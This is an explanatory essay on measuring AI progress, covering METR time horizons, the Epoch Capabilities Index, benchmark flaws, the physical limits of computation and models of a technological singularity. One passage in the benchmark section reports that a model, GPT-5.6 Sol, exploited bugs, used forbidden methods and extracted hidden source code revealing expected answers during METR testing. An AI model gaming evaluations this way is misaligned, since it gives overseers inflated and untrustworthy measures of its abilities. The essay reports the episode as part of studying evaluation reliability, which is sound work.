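The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

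A steady doubling time for AI time horizons does not necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### One number from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score for each AI system. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Every system has a capability *C*, and every test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. The expected score is

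1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. No system has to take every test, because overlapping tests link the systems, much as chess ratings link players who have never played each other. The table shows two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Capability of the system | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
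|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

Each ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success on these tests by about 2.7. The easy test hardly distinguishes a system at 160 from one at 170, but the hard test does. The index can therefore keep rising after systems saturate individual tests, as long as someone adds harder ones.

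Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version has sped up much more. METR estimates that it has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

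These rates describe how fast new systems improve on old ones in the kinds of test each index includes. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a rise from 150 to 165 does not mean a system is 10% more intelligent. Whether progress has sped up also depends on the choice of scale, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. The ECI compares AI systems only with one another, so it cannot show when they pass people.

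### Tasks that AI systems still do badly

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

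This fits how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and receives a reward for success. Success is easiest to reward when a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program or verifying a calculation. A computer cannot easily check whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

AI systems are also unreliable at some ordinary work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80% on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks such as shopping and budgeting, up from 49.3% for a model released nine months earlier. At these rates, someone has to catch many failures, though the scores do not show that people would do better. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its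 Head Gets Dumb* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wants, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

AI agents succeed less often at real work than METR's time horizons suggest. A system that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a working week should succeed well over half the time at tasks that take an afternoon, yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a 46% success rate for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to the tests, which favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result. OpenAI's staff may also have assigned harder tasks as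 the agents improved, which makes the gap hard to measure.

### Why a high score can mislead

Tests contain mistakes. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Such mistakes usually lower a good system's score, because it loses marks for correct answers. If 29% of the official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 71%, and a score of 90% would suggest that it had learned the answer key.

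A test's answers can end up in a system's training data, which include much of the public internet. ARC Prize therefore reports record scores only on tasks that it does not publish. FrontierMath scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some from the company.

A system can also find the answers during the test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

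A score that is accurate and honestly earned may still cover only a narrow range of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ord warns that a system with an infinite time horizon could therefore still lack important abilities. He adds that another system might be much more capable even at the skills METR tests, because it could solve harder problems with far less computing power. He also thinks performance may level off wherever there is no clear way to rate the output, and METR's results on judgment are early evidence for that.

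Tests cause a different error once systems can answer nearly every question. A score of 98% on Tier 4 does not show how much mathematics a system still cannot do. New tests have the opposite bias at first. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low, and a rapid rise from there partly reflects that selection.

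### Ahead of which humans, and at what?

AI systems have passed humans at some tasks but not at every task. The clearest cases are chess and Go, where programs have beaten the best players. AI systems have probably also passed humans at mathematics problems with checkable answers, at least when the human is one person with limited time. On ARC-AGI-3, the evidence shows only that Astra is better than a typical person.

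A system could have a few odd failures and still be better than people at *nearly* all intellectual tasks, but judgment is a large part of intellectual work. Managers, editors, judges and scientists all spend much of their time deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good, and nobody has a test with a measured human baseline for most of that work.

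## How far are today's computers from the physical limits of computation?

Physics has no unit for intelligence, but it has units for the energy, space and time a computer uses. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd combined the known limits on these to calculate the most a one-kilogram computer could ever do, which is far beyond what any existing machine can do. The way engineers build and connect chips imposes much lower limits.

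### Four limits on any computer

Erasing information takes energy, as the physicist Rolf Landauer explained in 1961. The laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one. A bit that a computer is about to erase may be 0 or 1, but afterwards it is 0 in either case. The difference has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

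*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2.

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, is enough for about 350 billion billion erasures.

Von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least this much energy, but Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so. Swapping 0 and 1 loses no information, because a second swap undoes it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in such reversible steps. Ordinary chips routinely erase bits, so Landauer's minimum applies to them but not to every possible computer. Lloyd adds that even a reversible computer would have to erase its errors.

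Energy also limits speed. Suppose a bit is in an equal mixture of two quantum states, one with energy 0 and one with energy 2*E*, so its average energy is *E*. In quantum mechanics the two parts drift out of step at a rate of 2*E*/ħ, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The bit has flipped when they are half a turn (π) apart, which takes a time of

*t* = πħ / 2*E*.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system's average energy limits how fast it can change. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise this total, because if twice as many parts share the same energy, each runs at half the speed.

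The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a given space. A particle of light fits into a sphere of radius *R* only if its wavelength is not much longer than *R*. Shorter wavelengths mean more energy, so each particle needs an energy of at least about ħ*c*/*R*, where *c* is the speed of light. If each particle carries about one bit, particles with total energy *E* can store roughly *RE*/ħ*c* bits. Bekenstein's exact bound is about nine times that.

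Finally, no signal travels faster than light. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a chip AI companies have used widely since 2022. A signal would need about 1,800 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres long. A large machine can therefore do many things at once, but its distant parts can't respond to each other quickly.

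### One kilogram of matter at the limit

A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*². A one-kilogram computer that could use all of that energy could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second under the Margolus–Levitin limit. Lloyd estimated that such a computer with a volume of one litre could store about 10³¹ bits, the amount that radiation with the same energy could hold in that space. Bekenstein's looser bound would allow about 10⁴² bits.

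Nobody expects to build this machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, getting rid of the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun gives off. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's speed limit further, by a factor of a thousand for a machine that does many things at once and a billion for one that works step by step.

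Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second without exploding. But reading even a hundredth of its memory one bit at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

### A chip, a brain and Landauer's minimum

AI chips mostly do floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers in a form like scientific notation. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

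Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the minimum energy needed for an operation on 8-bit numbers. The operation takes two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to account for intermediate steps. Erasing ten bits takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, but we don't know how many operations it performs. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do everything a brain can do. His main range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

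| System | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 7 × 10⁻¹³ J | 24 million |
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 70 million |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 700,000 |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 7,000 |
| Ten erasures at room temperature | – | – | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 1 |

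Takahashi and Hayashi call the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI. The brain is about 35 times as efficient as the H100 on the middle estimate and 3,500 times as efficient on the high estimate, but on the low estimate the H100 is about three times as efficient as the brain.

The range is so wide because nobody knows which details of the brain matter. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allows one to 100 operations for each signal, which gives his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

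Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, whose job engineers can partly reproduce. An old estimate of the retina's work, based on detecting edges and motion, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, while newer neural-network models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. If imitating each neuron took a deep network like the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, imitating the whole brain might take about 10²¹.

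Landauer's principle suggests an upper limit on how many operations a computer needs to match the brain. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If each operation the computer needs corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, the computer needs no more than that many operations a second. In his full report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. One gap is that a physical process can use little energy and still take many operations to calculate. A soap film, for example, settles into its shape with very little energy, but a computer may need millions of operations to find the same shape.

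If the middle estimate is right, a single H100 already does enough arithmetic for one brain, but it doesn't have enough memory. At one byte per synapse, a brain would need at least 100 trillion bytes. An H100 holds about 80 billion, so holding that much would take more than a thousand chips. Carlsmith also stresses that finding the right software may be very hard.

### How much more efficient can chips become?

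Takahashi and Hayashi describe Landauer-scale limits as benchmarks far beyond current hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated a nearer limit, the one for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They considered the energy a chip loses by switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leaking current, and concluded that leakage hardly matters in the best case.

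A transistor needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy just to hold a bit reliably. Even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, or perhaps 3,000 including the circuits that control it. Wires are harder to improve, because the charge they need per millimetre has barely changed in 15 years. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the best possible efficiency for each draw.

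Their central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, give or take a factor of about five, so the true limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, or until the early 2040s counting from the H100's release. Newer chips have already achieved part of that gain. Forethought put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ operations per joule, seven times the H100's figure, although some of the difference probably comes from computing with less precise numbers.

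The estimate covers only one kind of computer, leaving out reversible circuits, signals carried by light, and designs that calculate inside the memory. Forethought thinks other technologies could bring the total gain to about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's minimum, and that reversible computing might go further. Nobody has built a competitive AI chip in any of these ways.

For now, electricity is not the main cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. But if chips become much cheaper and electricity does not, the limit on energy efficiency will also limit how cheap computing can get.

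### Moving data takes longer than calculating

A chip uses much of its energy to fetch numbers. In the figures Ho and colleagues collected, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it, so engineers design chips to use each number many times after fetching it.

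Moving data also takes time, and this may limit the largest training runs sooner than energy does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled a run in which thousands of chips train one neural network for three months. The chips process the training data in batches, and after each batch they must combine their results and update the network before starting the next. Within a batch, each layer can be computed only after the one before it.

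Suppose a network has 200 layers, and each batch passes forwards and then backwards through all of them, with a delay of at least ten microseconds per layer in each direction. Each batch then takes at least four milliseconds, so at most about two billion batches can be processed in three months. Adding chips doesn't raise that limit, because the delays occur one after another.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with 2024 technology, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting once a run exceeded 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times the largest run up to then. The best available connections could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰. At about 10³¹, the delays alone would fill the three months. If runs kept growing about fourfold a year, companies would reach the first of these limits in about 2027 and the last in about 2031.

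These limits are less strict than Landauer's. Better connections might allow runs up to 100 times larger, and bigger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers could raise the limits further, though both may be hard. The limits apply to training one network, not to running many copies of it. A million copies working on separate problems don't have to exchange data every few milliseconds, so a company that can't train a larger network can still use more chips to run copies.

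### When would heat become a problem?

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the Earth's limited capacity to absorb that heat, rather than data or money.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, if AI data centres used 10 gigawatts and their power use doubled every year, they would give off about 1,300 terawatts of heat after 17 years, roughly 1% of the absorbed sunlight. That would heat the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Powering the data centres with solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

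Zhu and Zhu are right that exponential growth would reach this limit of 1,300 terawatts within decades. But the limit is about 65 times the power humanity uses today, so money seems likely to run out first. Forethought, which considers available energy rather than heat, also estimates that Earth could supply about 100,000 times the power that AI chips used in early 2025.

### Roberts and the black hole

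In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts, a physicist who works on AI at MIT and the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes the best-known argument that extreme AI scenarios ignore physics. He objects that they consider what is logically possible rather than what is physically possible. People imagine an AI with unlimited computing power and conclude that it could do anything, but AI runs on chips, and "there's no such thing as unbounded computation".

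His first limit is money. When he wrote, a computer that could train a leading model cost about $100 million, and he assumed that each generation would cost ten times as much as the last. On that assumption, private companies could pay for two or three more generations, up to perhaps GPT-6 or GPT-7, and the whole world economy could pay for about five. His second limit is technology, because silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat causes errors. Even if someone overcame both limits, about 10³⁷ chips in one place would collapse into a black hole.

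The last figure is correct. A black hole's radius grows in proportion to its mass, whereas the radius of a pile of servers grows only with the cube root of its mass, so a large enough pile becomes a black hole. For servers of the size and weight Roberts uses, this happens at about 150 million times the mass of the sun, when the pile's radius is nearly three times that of the Earth's orbit.

However, this limit is so remote that it hardly constrains anyone's forecast. Turning the entire Earth into such servers would yield about 4 × 10²³ chips, less than a ten-trillionth of what a black hole requires, and running them would take about as much power as the sun gives off. Roberts concedes most of this. He asks whether an AI could do anything with 10³⁷ chips that it couldn't do with 10³⁶, and he concludes that physical limits probably don't matter to people who think of AI as a technology, even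 an extremely transformative one, but do matter to people who think of it as an infinitely powerful god.

His nearer limits are more useful but less certain, because they depend on budgets and inventions. OpenAI has already released GPT-6, which is at the lower end of his count, though a version number is weak evidence of what a model cost. He also grants that better algorithms could achieve more with the same number of chips.

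Roberts's general complaint is only partly justified. Physics does rule out some imaginable feats, such as examining every legal position in Go. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ of them, and even Lloyd's exploding kilogram, examining a new one with every operation, would need more than 10¹¹⁹ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet programs beat the best Go players while examining only a tiny fraction of the positions. To show that a particular scenario is impossible, a physicist has to show that every way of achieving it would take too much computation. Roberts mentions an AI that makes artificial life and one that simulates people perfectly, and admits he doesn't know whether physics forbids either.

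### How much room is there above the human level?

A data centre whose chips draw one gigawatt and match the H100's efficiency does about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, that is enough arithmetic for 1.4 million brains, and his full range gives 14,000 to 140 million. If chips reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for CMOS, the same power would do enough arithmetic for about 300 million brains by the same middle estimate. Hardware limits are therefore no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

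Software can also improve. Forethought estimates that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations, and it guessed, before OpenAI built GPT-6, that training that model would take 10²⁹. If the operations were equally useful, matching human learning would make training 100,000 times more efficient. Forethought thinks that better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's could make it a further ten thousand to ten billion times more efficient. These are guesses, but some limit must exist, because a computer with a finite memory can run only finitely many programs, and one of them must be the best.

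Forethought estimates gains of about 10¹² from software, 10⁶ from chips and 10⁵ from power generated on Earth. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 10²³ in effective compute, a measure that counts doubling software efficiency as equal to doubling the number of chips. Using all the sun's energy would raise the factor to 10³².

A factor of 10²³ is about 76 doublings. On Vinge's pessimistic guess, each doubling adds the same step in ability, so machines would gain about 76 steps rather than become 10²³ times as capable. We don't know how large each step would be, so 76 of them might take machines far beyond any human or only modestly beyond.

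Genewein, Franklin and colleagues list the same physical limits in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report. They accept that these limits don't settle whether a superhuman AI could do particular things, such as curing ageing, but still think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They work for a company that builds such systems, but calculations comparing brains with data centres support their view as far as hardware is concerned.

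These limits mean that growth in computing must end, so no real machine can follow a hyperbolic curve to infinity. Ord points out that such a curve could still describe progress well for a while. If the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the curve might cover an enormous range of capability even if it fits for only a short time.

Physical limits also don't determine how quickly computing approaches them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by Forethought's factor of 10²³ in 23 years. If it doubled every two years instead, the same growth would take about 150 years.

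## Does the singularity require change without a speed limit?

Physical limits mean that no real machine can become infinitely capable or infinitely fast. If the singularity were a date on which progress becomes infinite, skeptics could dismiss it without studying AI. Some critics read it this way. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, explains that a function usually breaks down because its value tends to infinity, and that here "the function is the rate of progress itself".

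One way to test this reading is to write self-improvement as an equation and see what it would take to reach infinity.

### How capability feeds back into progress

Economists and AI researchers often use this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is capability, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* describes how much existing capability helps with further improvement. If *r* is 0, existing capability doesn't help, so capability rises by the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is 2, doubling capability makes improvement four times as fast.

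The table shows systems that start with a capability of 1 and take one year to double for the first time.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Capability after ten years | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 26 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 1,024 | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | About 65,000 | Year 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | – | Year 3.4 |
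| 2 | Half as long | – | Year 2 |

Under this equation, growth leads to a mathematical singularity if and only if *r* is above 1. With *r* at just 1.01, capability becomes infinite in about year 145, but after ten years it has reached only 1,284, compared with 1,024 for exponential growth. Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to reliably tell the two apart.

The value of *r* depends on how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 with two kinds of diminishing returns:

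- Researchers get in one another's way. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, so if λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41% more progress.
- Ideas get harder to find. Each time capability doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research, better technology also supplies more researchers, because an AI system that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips. Ord shows that *r* then becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

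For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce raises the growth rate by 41%, and the scarcity of good ideas lowers it by 19%. Overall, the growth rate rises by about 15%, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β were 0.7, the scarcity of ideas would outweigh the extra workers, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and there would be no singularity. The equation therefore allows infinite growth, but we can't use it to predict infinite growth without measuring λ and β.

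### Machines that speed up their own design

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that this pace is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. In his model, once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years.

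In his equations, how soon computing power becomes infinite depends on how much people spend on artificial computer scientists. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community of computer scientists at the starting price, it takes less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold adds only about 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

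Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the assumption most likely to fail in his own equations was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still considered it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He compared the result to receiving a century's great advances, including relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers, in a single year.

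Ord gives a simpler version of the model. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because some step, such as training the next system, takes at least that long. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month.

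| Doublings completed | Speed | Month reached with no floor | Month reached with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 47.99995 | 61.5 |

With the floor, computers are 64 times as fast at month 47.5 as at the start, and their speed then doubles every month, which is exponential growth. They are still 64 times as fast at month 48, when the original model gives infinite speed. The floor removes the infinity but delays a millionfold rise by only 13.5 months.

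In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled the world's knowledge and the speed of its computers to find out how strong the feedback between them has to be for a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If only people do research, at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers contribute too, growth looks exponential for a while and then speed rises to infinity.

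Moravec decided that this was too optimistic, since a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of adding to it. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. Knowledge still became infinite in a finite time when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge (*r* = 2 in the growth equation), but it grew exponentially when computing power was directly proportional to knowledge (*r* = 1). In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) confirmed that any exponent above 1 produces an infinity, though the infinity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1.

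### Can a generation take no time at all?

Moravec's equations treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement helped with research as soon as it was found. Real feedback happens in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl of feedback gets louder in steps of that length. Steps that short hardly matter, but one generation of AI systems may take months to produce the next.

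If *r* is 2, *k* is 1 and capability starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system can instead improve only once per unit of time, adding the square of its capability each time, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite.

Ord generalized this in a theorem, published in August 2026. Capability reaches a mathematical singularity if it meets both of these conditions, and otherwise it doesn't:

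- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
- Capability grows past every finite level as the generations continue.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability never passes some fixed level, it can't become infinite, however many generations there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability grows without limit over the generations, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and capability exceeds every finite level by then.

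Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose they are one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. A million generations take about 14 years and a billion take about 21, and the total grows without limit. But if the times are one year, then a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many generations take less than 1.65 years.

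Whether capability ever becomes infinite depends surprisingly little on how much each generation adds. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each generation multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, capability after four generations, or just over two years, is a number with 620 digits. It never becomes infinite, because the generation times shrink slightly too slowly. In his contrasting example, the times shrink slightly faster, but each generation adds only 1, then a half, then a third and so on. Capability is about 3.1 after four generations, but it becomes infinite after about a century. We therefore can't infer how fast a curve rises in the years people care about from whether it has a singularity.

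Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many feedback loops of different lengths. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving how a model learns from its initial training data takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that organizes a model's work, may take seconds. But a short loop improves only a small part of the system. If an unchanged model keeps rewriting its own scaffold, it will probably soon run out of useful changes.

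If every generation still multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

- **Phase 0:** Humans do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI systems take over more of the research, so generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
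- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The reworked version of Solomonoff's model enters phase 2 once each doubling takes one month. If each generation added a fixed amount of capability instead of multiplying it, growth in phase 2 would be linear. Ord's scheme has both a speed limit and a ceiling, and it still describes an intelligence explosion.

### Who predicted infinity?

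The count of nine theories of the singularity that Fisher and Severini cite comes from the philosopher Anders Sandberg. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the nine and adds, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible." His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume an infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

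Kurzweil, the usual target of the charge, rejected infinite growth several times. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that growth rates before the middle of this century "will still be finite", but so extreme that they will seem to rupture human history. In the epilogue he called the computing capacity of the universe "decidedly finite", at around 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. According to *Singularity as phase transition* (2011), he derived equations for hyperbolic growth in his appendix but dismissed them because he found it hard to imagine finite matter producing infinite knowledge.

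Ord found the same doubt in a 2003 discussion between Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil couldn't explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred an equation in which the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. Growth would be faster than any exponential but never infinite, like Henry Adams's repeated squaring.

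Kevin Kelly criticized the idea of the singularity on his blog. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he meant the word as a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole. Outsiders can hardly see past the horizon, but nothing there is infinite.

Some of Kurzweil's popular examples can be read as implying change without a speed limit. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He cites Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's progress would have taken 20 years at the pace of the year 2000, that the same amount of progress would next take 14 years, and then seven. If the time kept halving from 14 years, infinitely many such steps would fit into 28 years.

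But ordinary exponential growth gives nearly the same numbers at first. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Starting in 2000, the first 20 years' worth of progress at that year's rate takes 12.5 years. The next three equal amounts take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second interval is about half the first, but the later ones shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

Good's and Vinge's predictions did not require infinity either. Good only claimed that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway", and exponential growth is finite at every date. In the slides of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he listed books by Kurzweil and Moravec as examples of a soft takeoff, which takes years. Only Adams, with his straight line to infinity, came close to predicting what the skeptics describe, and he wasn't thinking of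 intelligent machines.

### Population and the infinity that never came

Sandberg reports that some economists require that knowledge can't become infinite in finite time and choose their equations to fit, which leaves little besides exponential growth. He sees no reason for this requirement, because a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful.

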